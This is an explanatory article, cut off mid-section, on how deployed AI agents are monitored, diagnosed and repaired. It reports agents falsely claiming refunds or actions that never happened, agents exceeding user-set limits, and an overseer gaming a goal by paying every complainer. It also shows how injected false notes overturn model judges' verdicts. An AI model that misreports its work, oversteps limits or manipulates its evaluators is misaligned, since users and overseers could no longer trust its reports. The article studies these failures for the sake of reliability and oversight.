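# How deployed AI agents find and fix their own performance problems

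## What does it mean for an agent to diagnose and repair itself?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool such as a database or a payment service, reads the result and plans again until it has finished its task. Companies use agents in customer support, programming and research. When an agent goes wrong, engineers usually read the logs and complaints, look for the fault and correct it by hand. In a self-repairing agent, software does some or all of that work. The software, often itself a language model, detects that the agent is performing badly, works out why, chooses a fix and applies it. The idea is older than language models, and most of its vocabulary comes from a programme for self-managing computers that IBM began in 2001.

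### A refund agent

An online shop might use a support agent to answer questions about orders and issue refunds. A language model writes the replies and picks the next step. Everything around the model is the harness: the written instructions, the memory of earlier conversations, the tools that look up the returns policy, verify a customer's identity and pay out money, and the code that connects them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Repair also has to consider both, because a wrong refund may come from a weak model or from one bad sentence in the instructions, and the sentence is much easier to change.

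Each conversation leaves a trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the conversation ends. The refund agent can end a trace with "your money is on its way" when no refund exists in the payment system.

An evaluator is whatever scores the agent's work: a rule, a statistic, another model or a person. Anthropic sketches a set of evaluators for a refund task very like this one. Code checks that the agent called the identity check, that the refund went through and did not exceed 100, and that the ticket is closed. It also caps the conversation at ten turns. A second model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Coded checks are cheap and give the same answer every time, but they fail valid replies that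 nobody foresaw. Model evaluators can handle free text, but their scores vary between runs and need checking against human judgement. People are slow and expensive, but they remain the standard for the other two. According to OpenAI's *Trace grading*, scoring whole traces as well as final answers gives more evidence of why an agent succeeded or failed.

Now suppose the shop extends its returns window from 14 days to 30. Staff update the policy page but forget that the agent's instructions still say "we accept returns within 14 days". The agent then refuses returns on day 20, without any error message. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of how to operate agents in service, that an agent can run to completion and still give a wrong answer.

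### The loop that IBM described

In October 2001 IBM claimed in a manifesto that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing. Applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and companies needed skilled staff to install, tune and maintain them. IBM proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), set out the design that later work still uses. An autonomic manager monitors a managed element, which might be a printer, a database or a whole business application. It analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes the plan, drawing on a common store of knowledge at every step. The design is usually called MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

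*The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a set of IBM slides, defines each step in one line, and the definitions fit the refund agent fairly well.

- **Monitor:** collect details from the system and organise them into situations that need analysis. The shop's managing software gathers traces and scores, and registers that customers have reopened refund tickets at twice the usual rate since Monday.
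- **Analyse:** determine whether something needs to change. The software compares the reopened cases. In nearly all of them the policy tool returned "30 days" and the agent wrote "14 days", which leads back to the stale line.
- **Plan:** create or select a plan for the change. The software drafts new instructions without the line, tells the agent to take the window from the policy tool, and sets aside some stored conversations as a test.
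- **Execute:** carry out the plan. The software runs the test, installs the new instructions and keeps the old version in case it has to go back.
- **Knowledge:** hold what the other steps share. Here that means the traces, the current policy, the record of earlier repairs and the shop's goals.

Wang and colleagues divide the work on agents into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. This is the same loop, with analysis split in two and planning and execution combined.

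People still set the goals. Kephart and Chess expected self-management to greatly reduce human error but also to magnify the consequences of any error in those goals. For example, if the shop asks only for fewer reopened tickets, the managing software can meet that goal by having the agent pay everyone who complains. They therefore posed two engineering problems: getting the goals right, and making systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

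### Three distinctions

**In-run recovery** corrects a mistake only in the current run, whereas a **persistent fix** is a change that all later runs inherit. Suppose a customer objects to a refusal, and the agent looks up the policy again, apologises and pays. This recovery helps that customer, but the stale line that caused the refusal will still be there for the next one. Deleting the line would be a persistent fix.

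Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give a notation that makes the difference exact. They write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

where Γ is the architecture that controls the flow of work, ψᵢ the model at each node of that architecture, Cᵢ its context (instructions and memory) and Wᵢ its tools. A run on task *j* produces a trajectory τⱼ, in other words a trace, and some feedback rⱼ. A strategy *f* for self-evolution, their word for self-modification, turns the current system into the next one:

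Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

In-run recovery alone leaves Πⱼ₊₁ equal to Πⱼ, while a persistent fix changes at least one of the four parts. Fixing the stale line changes C. The aim is to find the *f* that gives the highest total score over the whole sequence of tasks, so the score has to measure what the shop wants. Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if its changes last, though they also discuss adaptation within a single task and don't draw a rigid boundary because the field is so young.

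Recovery can also hide the need for a fix. If the refund agent corrects itself whenever a customer protests, most outcomes look fine, and the customers who gave up without protesting don't appear in the reopened tickets.

An agent can repair itself, or a second system can repair it. IBM's design separates the manager from what it manages, and researchers on self-adaptive systems (software that adjusts itself while it runs) have kept that separation. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a managed system that serves the user and a managing system that looks after the managed one. In the shop, the managing system could be an overseer model that reads the day's traces every night and edits the refund agent's instructions. Alternatively, the refund agent could repair itself, for instance by saving "the returns window is 30 days" to its memory after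 a complaint.

Kephart and Chess thought that the line between manager and element might one day "melt away". Merging the two takes very little engineering with language-model agents, because their instructions and memory are text that an agent with a file-editing tool can edit. But the shop then loses an independent check, because a model that misread the policy during the conversation may misread it again when it looks for the cause. A separate overseer also lets the shop keep the evaluators, the refund limit and the previous version of the instructions where the refund agent cannot change them. The overseer is still another agent with faults of its own, so separating it does not make it reliable. Telford's architecture already had managers that managed other managers, but that leaves open who checks the top one.

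"Self-healing" in ordinary use covers both arrangements, and many systems that carry the label consist of one program repairing another.

Some agents repair other software rather than themselves. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* (2024) borrows the title of the 2003 paper and uses language-model agents as the manager. The agents run Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop built from microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and communicate over a network. They form a hierarchy and maintain the shop's services, and a benchmark tests them on tasks at five levels of autonomy. An agent could do this work very well without being able to change its own instructions.

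Experience with such agents is still partly relevant, because it shows how well a model can diagnose a live system and what happens when it acts on the diagnosis. But Wang and colleagues argue that agents fail in more varied ways than hard-coded software, that operators have to observe more of their inner workings, and that resolving a fault takes repeated attempts. When a crashed service is restarted, operators can usually confirm the fix by checking that it responds again. That check doesn't work for an agent with a bad instruction, because the agent keeps responding while the fault remains.

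### What a language model adds to the loop

IBM's early tools repaired only problems that somebody had already described. Telford presents a "symptom database", a file of text patterns to look for in logs, each paired with a solution. In one of his sample policies, for a certain type of server, the manager restarts the application if it has stopped while the service should be running. If a manager has forty such entries, an administrator can read them in an afternoon and know every repair it can make.

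Kephart and Chess's founding vision of self-healing, which they expected to take many years to achieve, still leaves the repair itself to a person. In their example, an upgrade to an accounting system installs five new modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then studies the log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the fault, and writes a ticket for a software developer, who debugs the module.

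The old loop allowed some flexibility. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a planner that selects the best option for the system's goals, but Telford's planner "creates or selects" a plan, and Kephart and Chess expected systems to experiment with their own settings. Still, engineers fixed the name and range of a setting such as cache size beforehand.

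A language model changes both ends of the loop, and at the input end it can read free text. Li and colleagues list uses at every step: turning unstructured logs into structured data, spotting anomalies from the meaning of a message, reasoning from written documentation, and reflecting on failed attempts to plan better ones. Unlike the old symptom database, which matched error codes, a language model can read a customer's complaint, the policy page and the agent's reply and find that two of them disagree. Most of the listed uses are only possibilities, since Li and colleagues found little work in the self-adaptive field itself and collected much of their material from neighbouring fields. They add that a model's output simulates human reasoning, which does not mean that the model reasons like symbolic AI, the older kind of AI built on explicit logical rules. The overseer in the shop could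 therefore give a plausible but wrong account of a fault.

At the output, the model writes a repair that did not exist before. This is the greater gain, but it also means nobody can list the managing system's actions in advance. To deal with the stale line, the overseer might delete it, add another line that overrides it, put a note in the agent's memory, send every dispute to a human colleague, or tell the agent to pay whenever a customer objects. All five would probably reduce the number of reopened tickets, but the last would be disastrous for the shop, and it differs from the others by only a few words. The overseer may also write a different repair from the same evidence, because model output varies between runs.

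The effects are as hard to list as the actions. Engineers know roughly what a restart does, but a new sentence in the instructions goes into every later conversation, so a sentence about returns can also change replies about lost parcels or gift cards. The shop can still list where the overseer may write. It can allow edits to the instructions and block edits to the payment tool, although it cannot foresee what the overseer will write in the instructions.

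### How much the software may do alone

An overseer's permission to make changes is separate from its ability to repair. An overseer that can write a good fix may be allowed only to raise an alarm. Most arrangements fit one of four levels of permission.

| Level | What the software does about the stale line | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Reports that customers are reopening refund tickets at twice the usual rate | Finds the cause, writes the fix and installs it |
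| Propose a fix | Identifies the line and drafts new instructions | Reviews the draft and installs it, or writes a better one |
| Apply after approval | Drafts the fix and installs it once a person agrees | Accepts or rejects the draft |
| Apply and report | Installs the fix and sends an account of what it changed | Reads the account afterwards and reverses the change if necessary |

The levels are based on IBM's. Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to start by collecting information for administrators, then advise them, and take over lower-level decisions only as people came to trust the automation. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) defines five levels. At the third, called predictive, the system recommends actions, which staff approve and initiate. At the fourth, called adaptive, the system takes the actions itself. The paper gives an early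 example of applying and reporting, in which an application server is about to freeze. Software compares live data with past problems, identifies the caches as too small, resets them without interrupting service and sends the administrator a report.

Software that applies fixes after approval always has permission to change the live agent, which software that only proposes fixes doesn't need. A person approves the fix in both cases, but when the software has that permission, only the approval step prevents a bad draft or an intruder from affecting customers.

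One system can have different levels of autonomy for different changes. The shop might let its overseer correct the returns window and report afterwards, but only let it propose a change to the refund limit. Full autonomy has been slow to arrive with either technology. In 2004, Telford wrote that most of IBM's customers were still at the stage of manual settings and scripts, well short of managers that pursue goals. In 2025, Gao and colleagues wrote that for language-model agents, self-evolution without human intervention was still an aspiration rather than the norm.

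## How does monitoring show that an agent is performing badly?

Ordinary software monitoring counts errors and measures response times. Neither number changes when the refund agent quotes its outdated 14-day window, and the server logs a success. To detect the fault, the monitoring software has to score what the agent did in the conversation.

### Failures without an error message

Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In the airline and shop tasks, nearly half of the failures ended with the agent claiming an action,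 such as a refund, that never took place. Such claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suspects that this check made the difference, but one such domain isn't enough to confirm it. Across all the tasks, false claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

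Sometimes the fault starts in a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tool replies that look successful but do not answer the request. An order tool might ignore a date filter and return the customer's entire order history. Even when the agent received a warning that the result had failed a check, it still reported the faulty number in 64.4% of runs. The agent's own query can also be wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its database query includes them.

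An agent can also produce a correct-looking answer with a bad method. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers business questions at a large online marketplace. With the stronger of two model configurations, all 30 answers to finance questions looked complete and plausible, but the traces showed that the agent had used the wrong source table in 15 of them and skipped the required breakdown of the figures in 27. In one case, its revenue totals were within about 0.3% of the correct ones, but it had left out the analysis explaining why revenue had changed.

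*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In one of them, error messages ended up in a cache where a model expected news items. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Failures like this are hard to spot because the model keeps working on input that would probably have crashed a conventional program. The system's 4,286 tests passed throughout most of the incidents, and a person reading the output noticed about 70% of them. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, all from a single system that Wu also runs, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how common silent failures are.

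### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day. In 950 of them, customers ask where their parcel is, and the agent gets 98% of those right. The other 50 are about refunds. If its accuracy on refunds drops from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy only drops from 97.6% to 95.6%, so an alarm that triggers below 95% won't go off.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that average scores are systematically biased, because they mostly reflect frequent, easy cases, while the most damaging failures are rare. It proposes scoring an agent on three dimensions. Quality is whether the result was correct. Suitability is whether the agent did the task appropriately, for instance by following its instructions and carrying out the required checks. Efficiency is whether the result justified the time, computation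 and human review it took. A refund agent that pays the right amount without verifying the customer's identity scores well on quality but badly on suitability, and a single combined score could hide the missed check.

Some of the scores come from rules and model judges, and the rest come from statistical checks that compare a measurement with its usual range. Each finding also gets a severity level, which later determines whether a person looks at it.

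Boston and colleagues also separate findings by scope. A within-run monitor compares the items the agent handled in one run, such as ten documents in an audit. A cross-run monitor compares a whole run with other runs. A structural monitor checks that the parts of the system are connected and that every input was processed. Scope matters for the stale refund line because every conversation since the policy change contains the same fault, so none stands out. A cross-run comparison would find nothing once the older conversations had dropped out of the baseline. A simple rule that compares the refund window in the agent's reply with the one on the policy page would catch the fault on the first day.

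### How a statistic flags an outlier

The statistical evaluators use z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. For document *d* in a run,

z = (x_d − x̄) / s

where x_d is the measured value, x̄ the average over all documents in the run and s their standard deviation. For a whole run *r*, Boston and colleagues leave that run out of its own baseline:

z_r = (x̄_r − x̄₋ᵣ) / s₋ᵣ

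Here x̄_r is the run's own average, and x̄₋ᵣ and s₋ᵣ are the average and standard deviation of all the other runs.

Suppose nine runs average 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, and a tenth takes 56. Its score against the other nine is (56 − 40) / 5 = 3.2. If the baseline includes the tenth run, the average rises to 41.6 and the standard deviation to about 6.9, so the score drops to about 2.1. A threshold of 3 catches the slow run only if the baseline excludes it.

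Boston and colleagues set the threshold at 2 for most evaluators and at 3 for timings, because a few very long times are expected. In a normal distribution about 2.3% of values lie above 2, so a shop with 1,000 healthy conversations a day would still get around 23 false alarms a day from each evaluator with a threshold of 2. Quality evaluators flag only unusually low values and efficiency evaluators only unusually high ones.

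The within-run formula includes the document in its own baseline, which limits how high a score can be, although the paper doesn't mention this. In a group of *n* values, no value can score above (n − 1) / √n, which is about 2.85 for ten documents. One of the within-run efficiency evaluators in the paper's experiment had a threshold of 3 and worked on runs of ten documents, so it could never have raised an alarm. It recorded no findings in 220 runs, which looks the same on a dashboard as good performance.

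Wu had a similar problem on a larger scale. For months, 67 checks had been running empty code, and all of them passed. Wu now tests a new check by introducing the fault it should catch, confirming that the alarm goes off and then removing the fault.

### A test on synthetic audits

Boston and colleagues tested their method on an agent that reviews documents for a financial audit. They generated 120 bundles of ten documents each for fictional manufacturing companies. They planted one error in each of 100 bundles, such as a wrong total, a mismatched quantity or dates in an impossible order. Each error had one of four levels of difficulty. The agent processed these 100 bundles both with and without the error, and the other 20 only without errors, for a total of 220 runs.

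The agent had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents only ever received one. All the evaluators used rules or statistics. The researchers left out model judges because the judges' own variation would have made the results less clear.

| Scope | Findings | Pattern across runs | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | 10,136 | Almost the same number in every run | The agent applied the invoice format to every document |
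| Across runs | 97 | In 41% of runs, usually one | Some runs extracted less data or spent unusual amounts of time on one stage |
| Structural | 220 | Exactly one in every run | The list of expected documents was longer than the list of processed ones |

Across the 100 pairs, the monitors behaved the same way whether or not the documents contained a planted error. The researchers had expected the variation in scores to separate the runs with errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that structural defects can mask errors in individual tasks, and that teams should start monitoring early and repair the connections between components before trying to detect smaller mistakes.

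The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The agent reported "no findings generated" for every document, and its comparison step had nothing to compare, so the planted errors could hardly affect what the monitors measured. Boston and colleagues expect complete masking only from defects that affect all documents alike. If the agent misread only long documents, errors in the short ones could still show up. The structural finding is also misleading, because the simulator had counted stray system files as documents, doubling the expected number from 10 to 20. The study contains no production data. Boston and colleagues write that the patterns resemble what they have seen in real deployments, but they give no figures.

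### Finding failures that nobody has described

Clustering finds patterns in traces before anyone interprets them, whereas rules and judges need somebody to decide in advance what counts as a fault. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system of the same name from the company Rival. The system divides traces into steps and turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the steps by assigning each one to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating this until the groups stop changing. A language model reads a small sample from each group and names it. New steps join the nearest group, so the language model doesn't have to read every trace, which would be too expensive with millions of steps.

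Dar gives five cases from production in which a cluster revealed a problem that no outcome score had shown. One cluster contained searches that had returned nothing. It turned out that a tool was mishandling valid search patterns and reporting that there were no matches. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks anyway, so no single run looked broken. In the other cases:

- agents investigated things outside the limits that the user had set;
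- they looked up the same unchanging fact from scratch in every run, which added up to thousands of wasted steps;
- they kept trying to use a program that nobody had installed, then gave up;
- they failed to log in to a service, across many unrelated runs, because somebody had revoked one credential.

These are anecdotes from the company's own users. Dar doesn't report how many failures the clustering missed or how many clusters were meaningless. Someone also has to look at a cluster called "search returned nothing" and suspect a fault. The method depends on repetition, so a single disastrous refund would probably go unnoticed in a large group of ordinary ones.

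Clusters can also show differences in accuracy that an average hides. Dar applied Taxi to 10,515 runs in which four agents judged whether security warnings about code were real. When he grouped the runs by subject, leaving out one code repository with doubtful labels, the agents were right about a quarter of the time on some web and network security issues and up to 88% on third-party or test code.

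Once a team understands a failure, it can add a permanent check for that failure to Taxi. The team can list past runs known to have failed, and if the check doesn't classify all of them as failures, Taxi reports an error in the check. This test would have exposed Wu's 67 empty checks at once.

### Tracing time and cost to a step

Slow agents don't trigger error alerts either. AWS's *Optimizing production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* recommends an alarm that goes off when the 95th percentile of response time exceeds 3 seconds, meaning that more than 5% of requests take longer than that. An average would hide the slowest requests. When the alarm goes off, an engineer opens the timeline of a typical slow request. Tracing software records each operation, such as a model call, tool call or memory lookup, as a "span" with a start time and duration, so the engineer can see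 which operations took the longest.

Waiting between calls can slow an agent down, as can a single long span. In AWS's demonstration, the agent looked up a customer and then that customer's order history, and each call waited for the previous one to finish. Three tool calls of 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds take 4.5 seconds if they run one after another, but only 2 seconds if they run at the same time. Only the timeline shows this kind of delay.

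Cost is harder to trace because an agent sends most of its history back to the model at every step, and providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. *TraceLab* (2026) measured sessions with coding agents and found that this repeated text made up 59.5% of the cost, even though providers charge only about a tenth of the normal input rate for it. Text that the models wrote made up 11.2%. A very long tool result early in a session therefore adds to the cost of every later step, so the step that looks expensive may not be the one that caused the expense. The average cost is also a poor guide to a typical session, because a few sessions cost far more than the rest. The average was $9.70 and the median $0.61, while the most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more.

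*Total Cost of Agency* (2026) points out that standard tools report a call's input tokens as one number, which hides how many came from text the harness added from memory. It measures that text directly with the provider's token counter. *AgentPProf* (2026) groups an agent's steps by purpose. In three failed attempts at the same software deployment, diagnosing login problems took up 46% of the tokens but only 21% of the operations, so counting operations alone would have understated its share of token use by more than half.

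A single expensive run is weak evidence of a fault. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), token use varies a lot between runs of the same task, especially on expensive tasks. A high cost may also be justified. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that using more tokens doesn't steadily raise the success rate, but that showing a step to be wasteful requires evidence of what it contributed. Efficiency can also be misleading when considered alone. Kolli and colleagues' weaker configuration took 41 seconds on average and their stronger one 119, but the weaker one was fast largely because it gave up early on 73% of its runs.

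### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges do much of the scoring. Boston and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, but choosing the better of two replies is a different task from checking whether an agent completed an action, such as issuing a refund.

AI judges have several well-documented biases. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists position bias (preferring the answer that comes first), verbosity bias (preferring longer answers), self-preference (preferring answers from the judge's own model family) and a weakness for assertive wording. It recommends showing answers in both orders and allowing the judge to answer "Unknown". *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the first three biases in recent judges that assess images as well as text, and verbosity was a bigger problem than position. *Judging the Judges* (2026)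 found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

A judge that reads one trace at a time is affected little by position bias but a lot by assertive wording. Advani tested how well five judge models could tell false successes from real ones, using AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Giving the best judge the full task specification didn't help, and it scored 0.63. The judges took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished, even though false successes end with such messages.

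Advani also reports that, when each method flags 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the conversations. The AUROC gap is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Half of the classifier's alarms were false when it flagged 10% of conversations, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani moved it from airline to retail conversations, or the reverse, without retraining.

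An obvious improvement is to give the judge tools so it can check the database itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on five sets of tasks. Adding a one-sentence note to the prompt, which falsely claimed that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five task sets, it was easier to make judges reject good work than accept bad work. Warnings and similar remedies only reduced the effect, and they also made judges ignore correct notes.

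This matters for automated monitoring because a quick first check often selects the traces that a judge then reads. If the judge's prompt mentions that the trace failed this check, the judge may simply confirm a false alarm. The overseer can avoid this by sending the judge the trace without mentioning the alarm. Using a judge from a different model family may reduce self-preference, but it doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. In Dar's security test, all four agents, which came from three companies, were wrong about the same 574 warnings. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 120.

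## How does the system find the cause?

The overseer learns from an alarm about refunds that something is wrong, but not what to change. Failure attribution is the search for the component and the step that caused a run to fail. It is difficult because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, an early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later.

### Where a failure shows and where it starts

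Suppose a customer bought the same kettle twice this month, once for 25 in a sale and once for 40 at full price. She sends back the full-price kettle and asks the refund agent for her money. The trace has six steps:

1. The agent lists her orders. The tool returns page one of two, which includes the sale kettle but not the other one. The agent doesn't open page two.
2. She also asked about a missing parcel, so the agent looks up where it is.
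3. The agent reads the returns policy and confirms that the sale kettle is within the 30-day window.
4. The agent refunds 25 for the sale kettle. The payment tool reports success and has no way to take the money back.
5. The agent sends her an email promising 25.
6. The agent closes the ticket.

The customer discovered the mistake when she read the email, but rewording the email wouldn't have fixed it. The amount was wrong because the agent had picked the wrong order, which it did because it stopped reading after one page.

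Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, assume that the later steps then go right, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step *t* is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Several steps can meet this condition. The kettle run would have succeeded if the agent had opened page two at step 1 or refunded the right order at step 4. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which here is step 1.

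*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a stricter test, which looks for the first action after which the database can no longer reach the correct final state. In the kettle run that is the payment at step 4, because until then the agent could still have gone back to the order list. Both answers are useful for repair, which could mean adding an instruction to read every page (for step 1) or a check before any payment (for step 4).

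Neither definition fits the stale returns window very well. The first wrong step is the agent's refusal, but the fault was already in the instructions before the conversation started. Wang and colleagues criticise step-based definitions because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on prompts written before the run. The overseer therefore has to trace the faulty step back to the part of the harness that produced it.

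### Asking a model to read the trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the trace of a failed run and ask what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on research questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The marking took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

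The models read the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, a model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step as the cause. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake, so a harmless error near the start can end the search too soon. In binary search, the model picks the half of the log it judges to contain the mistake, then halves that part in the same way until one step is left. A 64-step log takes six choices, but after one wrong choice the search can no longer reach the mistake.

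The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. The best step accuracy was under 9% on the runs from Magentic-One, the benchmark's only hand-built system.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier than naming the step because each agent usually acts several times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still blame the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. When a model simply screened the hand-built system's logs, it named the right agent in 53% of cases and the right step in 19%. Naming the agent doesn't help a shop with only one refund agent, because the shop already knows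 which agent handled the refund.

Step accuracy has improved since 2025. Naagarajan and Streif list best published figures of 28% on the hand-built system and 52% on the automatically generated ones. Some newer methods give the model explicit rules for choosing between candidate steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts the model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly, and to ignore later steps that only pass the mistake on. In the kettle run, this rule leads to step 1, because the tool had already reported a second page.

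Comparing several runs of the same task can also help find the cause, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up repeated runs by shared milestones, such as "found the order", and shows where they diverge. Yan, Wen and colleagues built it for human developers, whom they still consider indispensable for finding root causes.

### Sorting errors into types

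A shop with thousands of failed conversations needs to know which kinds of mistake recur. *AgentCompass*, which Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, built at the company FutureAGI, sorts errors into five categories:

- faulty reasoning or responses, such as invented facts;
- safety and security risks, such as leaked personal data;
- tool and system failures, such as rate limits and wrong settings;
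- gaps in the workflow, such as lost context or redundant actions;
- failures of reflection, such as not correcting course after an error.

AgentCompass first turns the trace into a numbered outline. A model plans how to examine the trace, then follows the plan and assigns each error it finds to a category. Next it groups related errors within the trace, scores the run on several qualities and writes a summary with a recommended priority. To find patterns across traces, AgentCompass turns each error into an embedding and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. Unlike the k-means method in Dar's Taxi, HDBSCAN can leave an isolated error ungrouped. AgentCompass then adds each ungrouped error to its most likely group if the match is good enough.

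It also stores earlier findings and adds relevant ones to the prompt for the next trace. This should help with faults it has seen before, but a stored diagnosis that is wrong could mislead the model, as the false notes misled Brown and colleagues' judges.

Kartik and colleagues tested AgentCompass on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people had marked the location and type of each error. On research tasks, it scored 0.657 for location but only 0.239 for getting both location and type right. On programming tasks, it scored 0.250 and 0.051. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own scored 0.546 and 0.183 on research tasks and 0.238 and 0.050 on programming tasks, on the same two measures. The company behind AgentCompass ran this evaluation itself with its own model, and the advantage on programming tasks is negligible. Finding an error in these traces also does not necessarily identify the cause. Naagarajan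 and Streif report that 81% of the TRAIL traces they examined contain more than one marked error, with about four on average.

A diagnosis can also seem better than it is. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses long traces into rows of thought, action and observation, diagnoses each run and then writes a report on many runs together. Six experts graded the reports without knowing which system had written them. For root-cause analysis, they gave the version that used the model GLM-5 between 5.0 and 6.5 out of 10 across three kinds of task, while a model judge gave the same analyses between 8.7 and 9.0. Neither set of grades was based on testing whether the suggested fixes worked.

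### Following the dependencies backwards

Long traces contain many steps unrelated to the failure. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STRACE, a system that removes these steps before diagnosis. A language model reads the agent's source code and draws a graph of its modules. Two modules are connected if one uses the other's output (a data dependency) or controls whether the other runs (a control dependency).

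A parsing program then goes through all the traces and calculates how often a run fails when a particular module has reported an error. It also records the order of calls, which exposes loops and dead ends. STRACE groups the failures by these patterns and keeps a few examples from each group. If modules fail without reporting errors, as in the kettle run, STRACE relies on the final outcome and the order of calls.

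For each example, STRACE starts at the step where the failure appears and works backwards through the steps it depends on. The kettle email depends on the payment, and the payment depends on the policy check and the chosen order, which came from the order list. None of these steps depends on the parcel lookup, so STRACE leaves it out. A model reads the remaining steps, looks for the point where the run first went wrong, and identifies the module responsible. STRACE then adds a general rule to that module's instructions.

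The graph keeps the order list in view, but the agent's failure to fetch the second page is not a step in the trace, so the model still has to detect the omission.

Chang and colleagues measured how much the agents improved but did not report how often STRACE named the right cause. On a benchmark in which agents prove that programs are correct, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. GEPA, a rival method for improving prompts, reached 47.2%. The percentages fit a test set of 106 tasks, which would make STRACE's gain about 17 tasks. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, success rose from 10.8% to 23.7%. That agent had only one set of instructions to change, so STRACE did not have to choose between modules, and the improvement must have come from selecting better evidence.

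### Changing one step and running again

A graph shows which steps could have affected the outcome. The system can test whether a particular step did by changing that step and rerunning the rest. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock.

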